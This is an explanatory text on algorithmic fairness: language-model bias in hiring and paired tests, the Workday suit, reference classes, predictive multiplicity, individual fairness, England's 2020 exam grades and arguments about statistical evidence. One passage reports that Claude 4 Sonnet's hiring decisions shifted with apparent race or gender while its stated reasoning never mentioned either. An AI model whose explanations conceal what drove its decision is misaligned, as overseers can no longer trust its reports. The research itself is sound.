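The AI Act's rules on training data suit a system like the lender's, which learned from past loans to judge new ones. An employer or insurer can use a general language model without supplying any past decisions. The employer can give it a job advert and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant, and the insurer can ask it whether to pay a claim.

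### Where the correlations come from

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Post-training, also called alignment, trains it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive replies. An employer screening résumés then defines the decision at the moment of use by writing a prompt. The prompt sets the features (whatever the résumé contains), the question and sometimes a rough threshold, such as an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

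A language model can pick up correlations from its training text, its tuning and its prompt. Text about work links skills and degrees to jobs, which is why the model can sort applicants, but it also links nursing to women. Tuning can make the model answer more favourably when a group is mentioned. The prompt can add other correlations, as in the experiment where recorded decisions on past cases influenced four of seven language models.

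Tuning doesn't erase what a model learned from text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that in three families of models, tuning mostly left stereotypes in the same places inside the model and changed their strength only modestly. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) looked at stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high after one stage of tuning and 3.1 times as high after the last. Tuning made women more common across jobs, but the stereotypes about particular jobs persisted.

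The lender could describe a shift by comparing its old borrowers with its new applicants, but a language model has no single training population that the employer could compare with its applicants. The training text isn't a list of applicants with the same features and a label for how each one did at this employer, and the tuning data and the prompt come from other sources. The employer therefore can't calculate importance weights or say whether it faces covariate shift or label shift. It could check the model against its own past hires, but those records have selective labels. Instead, researchers usually change one detail of an application and measure how the model's answer changes.

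### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers give the model two versions of an application that differ only in a name or another signal of group membership. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that signal. The test doesn't use records of who would have done well in the job, so selective labels don't affect it, but it also can't show whether the model picks good employees.

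In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions than for the female ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

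These versions differed in wording as well as names. The male ones contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the wording made up the rest. An employer that deleted names would therefore remove only part of the gap.

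Asking for an interview decision instead of a salary gives a different picture. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models for a yes or no on 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a typically White name and one with a typically Black name. Only pairs that get different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, so the gap was

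$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}=2.1\%$$

This is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points found in an earlier field experiment on large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results favoured women and the other two showed no clear gap.

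The age of the models can't fully explain why Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. What the model is asked may matter more. Text about pay reflects men's higher earnings, and a model could reproduce that gap when estimating salaries even if tuning has changed how it answers questions about whom to interview. Neither study tests this explanation.

### Why the direction of bias changed

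Several earlier studies found a disadvantage for minority applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wilson and Caliskan in which models often ranked candidates with White names above those with Black names. Those models matched résumés to jobs by comparing texts rather than answering questions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another test, with 42 prompt templates, in which models gave worse advice for names associated with women and ethnic minorities, and the worst advice for names associated with Black women.

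Gao and colleagues suggest that tuning reversed the bias, but they compared only finished models, which also differ in their training text. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten tuned models with their own pre-trained versions. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 occupations. The next table compares the results for 20 tuned models with those of earlier experiments on human employers. It shows how much more or less often candidates from each group succeeded than otherwise identical candidates.

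| Group | Human employers | Tuned language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +4% | +13% |
| Black candidates, compared with White | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | −41% | −6% |

Before tuning, the models hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Tuning multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates by about five and the penalty for disabled candidates by about 2.5, but it also multiplied the weights on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the advantage for women grew by roughly a tenth to a half, and the disability penalty shrank.

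Wang and colleagues suspect that disabled candidates gained less because less of the tuning data is about them. In the safety portion of the tuning data for the Olmo 3 model family, conversations supporting equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those supporting gender equality and 40% less common than those supporting racial equality. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody retrained the model on a different mix of data.

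*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten models before and after tuning, but found much weaker effects on how they treated race and gender. The shifts towards Black and female applicants were only 1 to 1.5 percentage points and came largely from a few unusual models. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Bone and colleagues used names to signal race and gender, whereas Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race, gender and disability outright. Tuned models may have learned to respond to such explicit statements.

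Age bias was more consistent. Tuning reduced callbacks for older applicants, identified by the graduation dates on their résumés, by 3.6 percentage points on average, and callbacks fell in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues also counted applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject. Tuning raised their share from 5.6% to 17.3%, compared with about 1% if each decision had been a coin toss. After tuning, the share was higher among older applicants (20.1%) than younger ones (14.5%). Most of the increase came from tuned models agreeing more about qualifications, which is partly an improvement. But an applicant whom all the models underrate would face the same problem at any employer using one of them.

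### When realistic detail defeats an instruction

One remedy is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple paired tests like those in earlier research, the instructions brought the gaps close to zero.

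The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding details about Meta widened the gap between Black and White candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, although the instructions hadn't changed. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

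The gaps reached 12 points across the experiments, and every gap favoured Black and female candidates. Gaps of similar size remained even after Karvonen and Marks removed one possible cause, the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds.

These results show a kind of distribution shift that the lender doesn't face. The résumés and the model can stay the same while the employer's prompt differs from the one tested. A fairness result for a language model therefore applies to one combination of model and prompt, and an employer that rewrites its prompt needs to test again.

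For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading its explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem. Removing names wouldn't have solved it, because models also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those with the same link to Georgetown or Emory. College affiliation acted as a proxy for race, though it may have signalled other things as well.

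Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's internal numbers. They averaged these numbers over texts about each of two groups and found the direction from one average to the other. If v is the model's internal state for a new résumé, u is that direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint between the groups, the edited state is

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

This moves every candidate to the same midpoint between the groups and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial service usually doesn't have. The experiments left out detailed job descriptions, so they were still simpler than real hiring.

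### What a paired test can miss

The bias measured in a language model depends on how the test signals a user's race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement, and recorded how each signal changed the answers. The changes for Black and White users were almost identical when the type of signal was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but changes for the same group were less alike when the type of signal differed (0.66). The direction of the measured bias also varied with the signal. A test that uses only names may therefore not show how a model responds to dialect in a claimant's letter.

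A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. In Gao and colleagues' study, one small Llama model gave different answers within 15% of the pairs, but the gap was only 3 points because most of the differences cancelled out. Nghiem and colleagues found a clearer case. They had models summarise each résumé under eight names, then had another model score the candidates. When the second model was given only the sentence assessing the candidate's fit, average scores hardly differed between groups, but swapping the name still moved a candidate across a threshold of 6 out of 10 in 9% to 10% of comparisons.

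Much of that instability had little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the assessment, running the same name again also changed it greatly. A paired test therefore needs repeated runs with the same name for comparison. An employer could also use repeated runs to find unstable cases and give them to a person, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

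Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that discrimination tests often measure the wrong output. They gave 250 invented résumés names associated with four ethnic groups and had five small language models summarise them for a hiring manager. On a standard measure of summary quality, which counts words shared with a reference summary, every model scored nearly equally across groups, and Llama-2-7B scored highest. But when another language model acted as the hiring manager and used Llama's summaries, it interviewed White candidates at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was under 2 points.

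The gap shrank when Llama wrote the summaries without seeing names, even though the simulated manager still saw the names, so most of the bias came from the summaries. Zollo and colleagues found that differences in tone, length and certain keywords would have been better warning signs. They did not intend the simulation to estimate bias in real hiring, and a human manager might react differently.

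Tests that try to provoke offensive answers have similar problems. Which chatbot looked fairest to women depended on which model wrote the provocative questions. In another test, Gemma-2-9B looked less biased than its smaller version when answering a single question, but more biased in the middle of a longer conversation. A developer could therefore release the more biased system even though it passed the test the developer chose.

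### The case against Workday

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, as Zollo and colleagues explain. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute, and disparate impact means using a neutral rule that puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage. A paired test mainly provides evidence about disparate treatment. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment, regardless of name. It passes the paired test, but if 25% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have such a gap, it rejects women more often. Detecting this disparity requires data on real applicants.

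Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells recruitment software, in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026, a federal judge allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

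The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that it only supplied software and made none of the hiring decisions. It also says two companies built the three features in question, using different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them.

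BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing on the class action is set for March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated, and paired tests of general language models can't show whether it did. If each employer configured the features differently, even a test of Workday's own software would show only how it behaved under the settings tested.

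## What a score can say about one person

Paired tests and group fairness measures compare averages over many people, but an applicant whom a lender has refused usually wants to know whether the rule was right about her. The lender can tell her that her risk of default is 30%. But she would take out the loan only once, and neither repaying it nor defaulting would show that 30% was the right number.

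Bjerring and Busch (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and identity*, use the term "statistical individual" for the list of features that a model has in place of a person and compares with other people's lists. Someone who sees Peter pocket an apple might judge him differently after learning that his children are starving. A model can use that fact only if somebody recorded it as a feature for both Peter and other people.

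### One woman in several groups

Suppose that of 100 of the lender's past borrowers who had missed a bill, 30 defaulted. A woman who has missed a bill applies, and the model scores her risk of default at 30%. The lender then learns which of the 100 had recently changed jobs. Of the 50 who had, 25 defaulted, and of the 50 who hadn't, 5 did. The applicant hasn't recently changed jobs, so her score becomes 10%, and the lender accepts her instead of refusing her.

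Both scores are calibrated. Of the people who score 30% on the old model, 30% default, and of those who score 10% on the new one, 10% do. The new model is more accurate, which is a good reason to prefer it. Its average squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the old model. But the lender could have recorded a different fact, such as whether each borrower rented their home.

| Defaults among 100 borrowers | Rented | Owned | All |
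|---|---|---|---|
| Had changed jobs | 22 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 25 of 50 |
| Had kept the same job | 3 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 5 of 50 |
| All | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 30 of 100 |

The applicant rents, so a model that used housing instead of employment would score her at 50%. A model that used both would score her at 30% again, but that figure is based on only ten people, three of whom defaulted. With so few people, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

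A person belongs to many groups, and each group can give a different probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this reference class problem in 1949. *On Individual Risk* (2014) makes the same point with the example of Sam, whose risk of dying within a year depends on which of his characteristics someone chooses to consider. Using all of them doesn't solve the problem, because nobody else shares Sam's exact combination and so there is no group from which to calculate a rate.

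In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) challenges a common argument for calibration within groups, which is that if scores are calibrated for both Black and white people, a given score means the same thing whoever receives it. Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among people who score 8, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but that doesn't determine which figure applies to Emily.

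Checking calibration in more groups helps, but only a perfect model would be calibrated for every possible group, because one of those groups consists of the people the model got wrong. Hu thinks writers on fairness overlook this problem because their examples feature people with only one characteristic.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities by building models and the applicant never had one true probability for the lender to find. That may be right about probabilities, but it doesn't help the lender decide which facts to record, and that choice determines whether this woman gets a loan.

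### Whether more facts would settle it

A lender might hope to avoid the choice by collecting many facts about many people. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, is a well-known test of how well such data can predict life outcomes. An American study had followed 4,242 families from a child's birth, around 2000, and the organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 features on each family, recorded up to age nine. For half the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job. The task was to predict the outcomes they had withheld, and 160 teams submitted valid entries.

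The organisers measured success by how much a model reduced squared error compared with giving everyone the average:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared error of the model}}{\text{squared error of the average}}$$

A perfect model scores 1. With the extra fact about jobs, the lender's predictions score 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19. The best entries in the challenge scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four features did nearly as well. The entries' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and the teams mostly predicted badly for the same families.

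The challenge doesn't show that such outcomes are unpredictable in principle, because a few thousand families are not many for 13,000 features. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They distinguish errors caused by having too few families to learn from, which more data could reduce, from errors that no algorithm could remove because the features don't contain the relevant facts. Some of those facts were events after the last survey, and others were things the surveys had never asked about or had measured badly.

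Savcisens and colleagues (2023), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, had far more data. They trained a neural network on Danish national registers covering millions of people, and it predicted deaths over the next four years better than the other methods they tried. This is progress in predicting outcomes from life histories, but they predicted a different outcome, so we can't infer from it how much better anyone could now predict evictions or school grades.

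### When equally accurate models disagree

The teams in the challenge mostly agreed, but good models often don't. In the lender's table, suppose one model uses only employment and another uses only housing. Each refuses 50 of the 100 people and is right about 70. They give opposite answers for the 20 people in the two small cells, including the applicant. The employment model accepts her and the housing model refuses her.

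In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) named this predictive multiplicity, also known as the Rashomon effect. Two models can give opposite yes-or-no answers about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Less accurate models can therefore disagree about more people. The lender's two models could disagree about at most 60% of people, and they actually disagree about 20%.

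Marx and colleagues searched for the largest differences in predictions among simple models trained on COMPAS data about reoffending. One model that was only 1% less accurate than the best model gave different predictions from it for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that 1% margin gave a different prediction from the best model.

Nobody has to go looking for a rival model to get disagreement, since chance is enough. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on the COMPAS data in the same way, each on a different random sample of the same training cases. For each person they calculated the chance that two of the models would agree. If $B_0$ models predict one outcome and $B_1$ the other, with B models in all, that chance is

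$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The measure of agreement is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. About half of the people scored below 0.7, meaning that at least 18 or so of the 101 models disagreed with the rest. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5, so chance in the sampling effectively decided their predictions.

A random seed, the number that fixes a computer's random choices, can have the same effect. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of a medical imaging task and a type of neural network. The models in each combination differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound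 dataset had only 546 training images and 156 test images. Nearly all the models in each combination were statistically indistinguishable in overall accuracy, so the test results were not a good reason to pick one over another.

These percentages can't be compared directly because they count different things, and some high percentages reflect small changes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that scored applicants to a selective American university from 1 to 10. One was trained on one year of past admissions and the other on two. Their scores differed for 73.2% of 19,545 applicants, but the average difference across all applicants was only about 1.5 points.

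Disagreement between models can also be modest. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. The models weighted the features quite differently but mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as never letting progress in rehabilitation raise a score, may have ruled out models that would have disagreed more.

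The disagreements in Catalonia mostly concerned people close to the threshold. They may also affect some groups more than others. On three standard datasets, *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found that switching to an equally good model would change people's results at different rates in protected groups than in other groups.

### What to do about disputed cases

The simplest remedy is to average several models. The applicant's scores of 50% and 10% average 30%, which is also the default rate among the ten people most like her. Averaging makes the result depend less on chance, but it doesn't necessarily help the person being scored. In this case, the lender would still refuse her.

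Another option is to let the models decide only where they agree. Cooper and colleagues combine averaging with a rule that abstains when the models are too divided, and Lockfisch and colleagues require all the models in a group of up to ten to give the same answer. Both report better accuracy on the cases the models decide, but somebody else has to decide the rest. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as those of Lockfisch and colleagues did on some chest X-rays, and adding more models of the same kind would not reveal these errors.

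*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers give deployers a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of equally good models that disagree with the majority decision. If 80 of 200 models would refuse the applicant, her ratio is 0.4, and the lender could send her case to a member of staff. The paper's experiments suggest that about 200 models are enough if each is trained on a different resample of the data. Changing only the settings and random seeds missed much of the conflict, so the figures from Lockfisch and colleagues may be too low.

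Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act supports their proposal because it calls for providers to report, where appropriate, how a system performs for specific persons. But the Act's phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that results by group are enough. They accept that their proposal goes beyond what the Act currently requires of deployers.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner in Catalonia the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their ordinary models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Part of the benefit may be specific to their data. For the later training years they could include only people who had already reoffended, so about 55% of the training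 cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and choosing the lowest score offsets that.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the disagreement between models to improve them. Suppose the lender finds 1,000 more borrowers who, like the applicant, rent and have kept their jobs, and 300 of them defaulted. The housing model predicted 50% for these people and the employment model 10%, so both were wrong by 20 points. Correcting each prediction to 30% reduces that model's average squared error for this group by 0.2², or 0.04. The lender then does the same for owners who have changed jobs. Each correction reduces the error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end, leaving two models that agree about almost everyone.

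The two models may agree on the wrong numbers. After these corrections, both of the lender's models give 50% to renters who have changed jobs and 10% to owners who haven't, although the rates in the table are 55% and 5%. The procedure makes no further corrections because the models no longer disagree. Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement, not truth. They also discuss Kasey, one of the people about whom models still differ after the procedure. There are few such people, so an organisation can give each of them a panel of experts or the benefit of the doubt.

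Several of these remedies end with a human decision, and the university experiment tested whether arbitrary differences between models affect such decisions. Lee and colleagues chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. When the scores differed, applicants whose higher score was shown were an estimated 0.4 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results also don't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would be substantial because only about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers read whole applications and used no cutoff, so the result may not apply to an office that processes cases quickly.

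### Treating similar people similarly

The applicant might compare herself with one other person instead of a group. If someone much like her got a loan, why didn't she? Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this complaint into a definition, now called individual fairness. It needs a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. A rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it is fair if, for every pair of people,

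$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of refusal. If the applicants are 0.05 apart, those chances may differ by at most five percentage points.

An ordinary threshold breaks this condition. If the threshold is 20%, someone who scores 19% is certain to get a loan and someone who scores 21% is certain to be refused, however alike they are. To meet the condition, the lender would have to use a lottery near the threshold, with a chance of refusal that rises gradually with the score. Refusing everyone would also meet the condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the rule that meets it with the smallest loss to the organisation.

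Individual fairness doesn't guarantee equal results for groups. Dwork and colleagues show that it ensures demographic parity only if the two groups are close to each other on the chosen measure. A decision-maker can also satisfy demographic parity and still treat individuals badly, for instance by deliberately accepting the wrong members of a group.

The hard part is choosing d, the measure of how similar two people are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) compares two job applicants who each have a year of experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. If a third applicant has a bachelor's degree and five years of experience, it is unclear whether the first is more similar to the second or the third, let alone by how much. The number of comparisons is also a problem, since 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded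 Awareness* (2018) notes that for large populations it may be infeasible even to write the measure down.

The lender could define similarity as having a similar risk of default, but that brings back the reference class problem. The applicant matches an owner who has kept the same job if the lender compares only employment, and a renter who has recently changed jobs if it compares only housing. The lender would have to decide which comparison counts before it could apply the definition. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the similarity measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it. Publishing the measure would let the applicant see which comparison the lender had made and argue against it.

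### England's exam grades in 2020

Ofqual's choice of reference class for A-level grades affected a whole country at once. Ofqual used a statistical formula, not machine learning, but the formula also used the records of earlier people to assess new ones. For most pupils, the reference class was those who had taken the same subject at the same school in the previous few years.

Schools sent Ofqual a proposed grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. According to Ofqual's technical report from August 2020, the formula first set the share of a school's pupils who would receive each grade:

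$$\text{share}=C+r\,(q-p)$$

C is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got that grade. The predicted shares, q for this year's pupils and p for the earlier ones, come from the national relationship between earlier exam results and A-level grades. The last term, r, is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results could be matched. Ofqual then assigned the grades in rank order.

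Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for a subject in which none of its earlier pupils got the top grade, A*. This year's pupils are slightly stronger, so q is 6% and p is 4%, and all of them have matched results. The share of A* grades is 0 + 6% − 4% = 2%, which is less than half a pupil. Leaving aside a later adjustment to national grade boundaries, the best pupil gets an A, however well she would have done in the exam. If 5% of earlier pupils failed and the predictions for that grade haven't changed, one of the 20 has to fail, even if the teacher expected everyone to pass.

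The teacher's ranking was the only new evidence of how a pupil compared with her classmates, and it could only move her up or down within the grades available to her school. Two equally able pupils at different schools could therefore get different grades, which would violate individual fairness if similarity between pupils were measured by ability.

Where a school had five or fewer pupils in a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead, because statistics based on so few results are unreliable. For slightly larger classes, it combined the teachers' grades with the formula's. Since teachers' grades were usually higher, this helped schools with small classes, many of them private. Across England, about 39% of the formula's grades were lower than those the teachers had proposed.

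Ofqual had a reason not to simply accept those proposals. When the authorities switched to teachers' grades, the share of A-levels graded A or A* rose from about 25% the year before to about 38%. The formula kept national results steady, as Ofqual intended, but that doesn't show that any particular pupil got the grade she would have earned. Ofqual also arranged autumn exams, which could measure a pupil's own performance, but by then most universities had filled their places.

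## Whether it is fair to judge a person by a learned pattern

An English pupil in 2020 could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils at her school had done. The lender refuses an applicant with a missed bill because 600 out of 2,000 other people defaulted. Both can object, "Don't judge me by my group." As an argument, the complaint runs like this:

1. Fairness requires judging people by facts about them.
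2. A score rests on how other people behaved.
3. So it is unfair to act on a score.

If it is unfair to judge a person by a learned pattern, better data won't solve the problem. For this reason, Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), sets aside biased error rates and similar faults, which are mostly problems with using algorithms badly. The unfairness would remain even if algorithms were used well.

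### Testing the two premises

The second premise is only partly right, because the applicant herself missed the bill. The lender learns the connection between missed bills and default from other people. Jorgensen describes the inference in general terms: this person has feature G, and a share x of the recorded people with G had outcome F, so we should be confident to degree x that this person has F.

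The first premise therefore has to forbid inferring that connection from other people. Hinsch argues in *Differences That Make a Difference* that no judgment of a person could meet this standard. Even if the lender knew that the applicant had repaid five earlier loans, it would need the generalisation that people who have repaid before usually do so again. The demand not to be judged by one's group then becomes a demand not to be judged by one's past, which Hinsch thinks nobody can reasonably make as a strict rule.

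Evidence in court also depends on generalisations. If a witness says she saw Jones hit a prison guard, her testimony counts against Jones only because witnesses are usually right about such things. Chiao (2023) uses this point in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* to argue against what he calls the Powerful Intuition, that there is a very important difference between showing something about many people just like you and showing it about you.

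The intuition is strongest in a standard example, in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and nothing shows which one held back. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but many people think a court shouldn't convict any of them on that figure alone. They would be happier to rely on a witness, even one who is right only 95% of the time.

The philosophers Enoch, Spectre and Fisher explain this by saying that the witness's evidence is sensitive to the truth. If Jones had not taken part, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the 99% figure would still have counted against him. Chiao replies that evidence can also track the truth across many cases. Convicting all 100 prisoners produces one wrong verdict and acquitting them all produces 99, so acquittal is better only if one wrongful conviction is worse than 99 wrongful acquittals.

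Enoch and colleagues also worry about incentives. A prisoner who knows that the court will convict everyone in the yard has less reason to obey the law. Chiao accepts this but expects the effect to vary, since people also obey the law for moral reasons.

The applicant's complaint is weaker than Jones's. Jones either hit the guard or didn't, and somebody could have seen it. The applicant hasn't repaid or defaulted yet, so there is nothing to witness. Chiao notes that some legal questions, such as whether to grant bail, are inherently about risk. Answering them requires generalising from other cases.

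### Statistical evidence and the rule of law

It might be wrong for a court to decide a case by statistics, even if they are good evidence. On one view of the rule of law, a court has to check that the state has lawful power over the particular person before it. Showing that the state has this power over most people like him would not be enough.

Chiao replies that the rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike. To do that, a court must decide which features of a case matter and ignore the rest, much as a model does. He also doubts that individual fact-finding by judges is the only possible check on state power. If speed cameras became reliable enough, for example, they could protect drivers from arbitrary fines better than a hearing would.

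American courts have not been consistent. Charles Shonubi was convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips, and the sentencing court had to estimate the total. It first took the amount he was carrying when caught and multiplied it by eight. The appeal court rejected that estimate, and prosecutors then offered statistics on other couriers at the same airport. The appeal court rejected these too because, as Jorgensen reports, they concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi.

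In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the same demand for individual evidence worked against the defendant. McCleskey presented statistics showing that Georgia was far more likely to sentence people to death for killing white people than for killing Black people. The Supreme Court upheld his sentence because he had not shown that any official had discriminated against him personally. So a rule against statistical evidence can make unfairness harder to prove, even though it also protects people from being judged by their group.

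Chiao claims that accuracy always counts in favour of a method, though other values can outweigh it. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should replace judges. His claim refutes the general argument against scores, but a decision-maker can still use generalisations badly.

### Using the available evidence and respecting choices

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines treating someone as an individual as using all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen discuss this definition using the example of Parker, a college's head of admissions. Parker rejects Muhammad after a brief look at his CV, because his name suggests that he belongs to a group with a higher crime rate. Parker could have learned more about Muhammad from the rest of the CV, so by Lippert-Rasmussen's definition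 he does not treat Muhammad as an individual.

By the same test, the lender fails the applicant if it could easily have asked about her job, since the answer would have cut her score from 30% to 10%. But the lender would also have to use relevant facts that count against her, such as her renting. If sex or ethnicity improved the predictions, the test would seem to require using those too, which the law may forbid.

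Eidelson, whom Munch and Knudsen quote, objects that the definition reduces a particular way of wronging people to a general duty to be careful with evidence. A weather forecaster who ignores half her instruments is careless too, but she hasn't wronged anyone by failing to treat them as an individual.

Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) distinguishes two senses of treating people as individuals. The first is deciding case by case. A law that requires a safety test for every dog treats dogs as individuals in this sense, unlike a ban on certain breeds. The second is a form of respect that people are owed because they are autonomous, meaning they shape their own lives. Adding features to the lender's model makes its decisions more individual only in the first sense.

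Respect for autonomy requires a decision-maker to take seriously the past choices through which someone has defined herself, and to remember that she can choose differently in future. Eidelson doesn't think that respect ever requires ignoring true and relevant facts. Sometimes respect even requires attention to race, because bias can distort the evidence of what a person has achieved.

On this account, the lender should consider why the applicant missed the bill. The missed bill shows little about her choices if she was in hospital at the time, and more if she spent the money on a holiday. The lender's only feature is the same in both cases.

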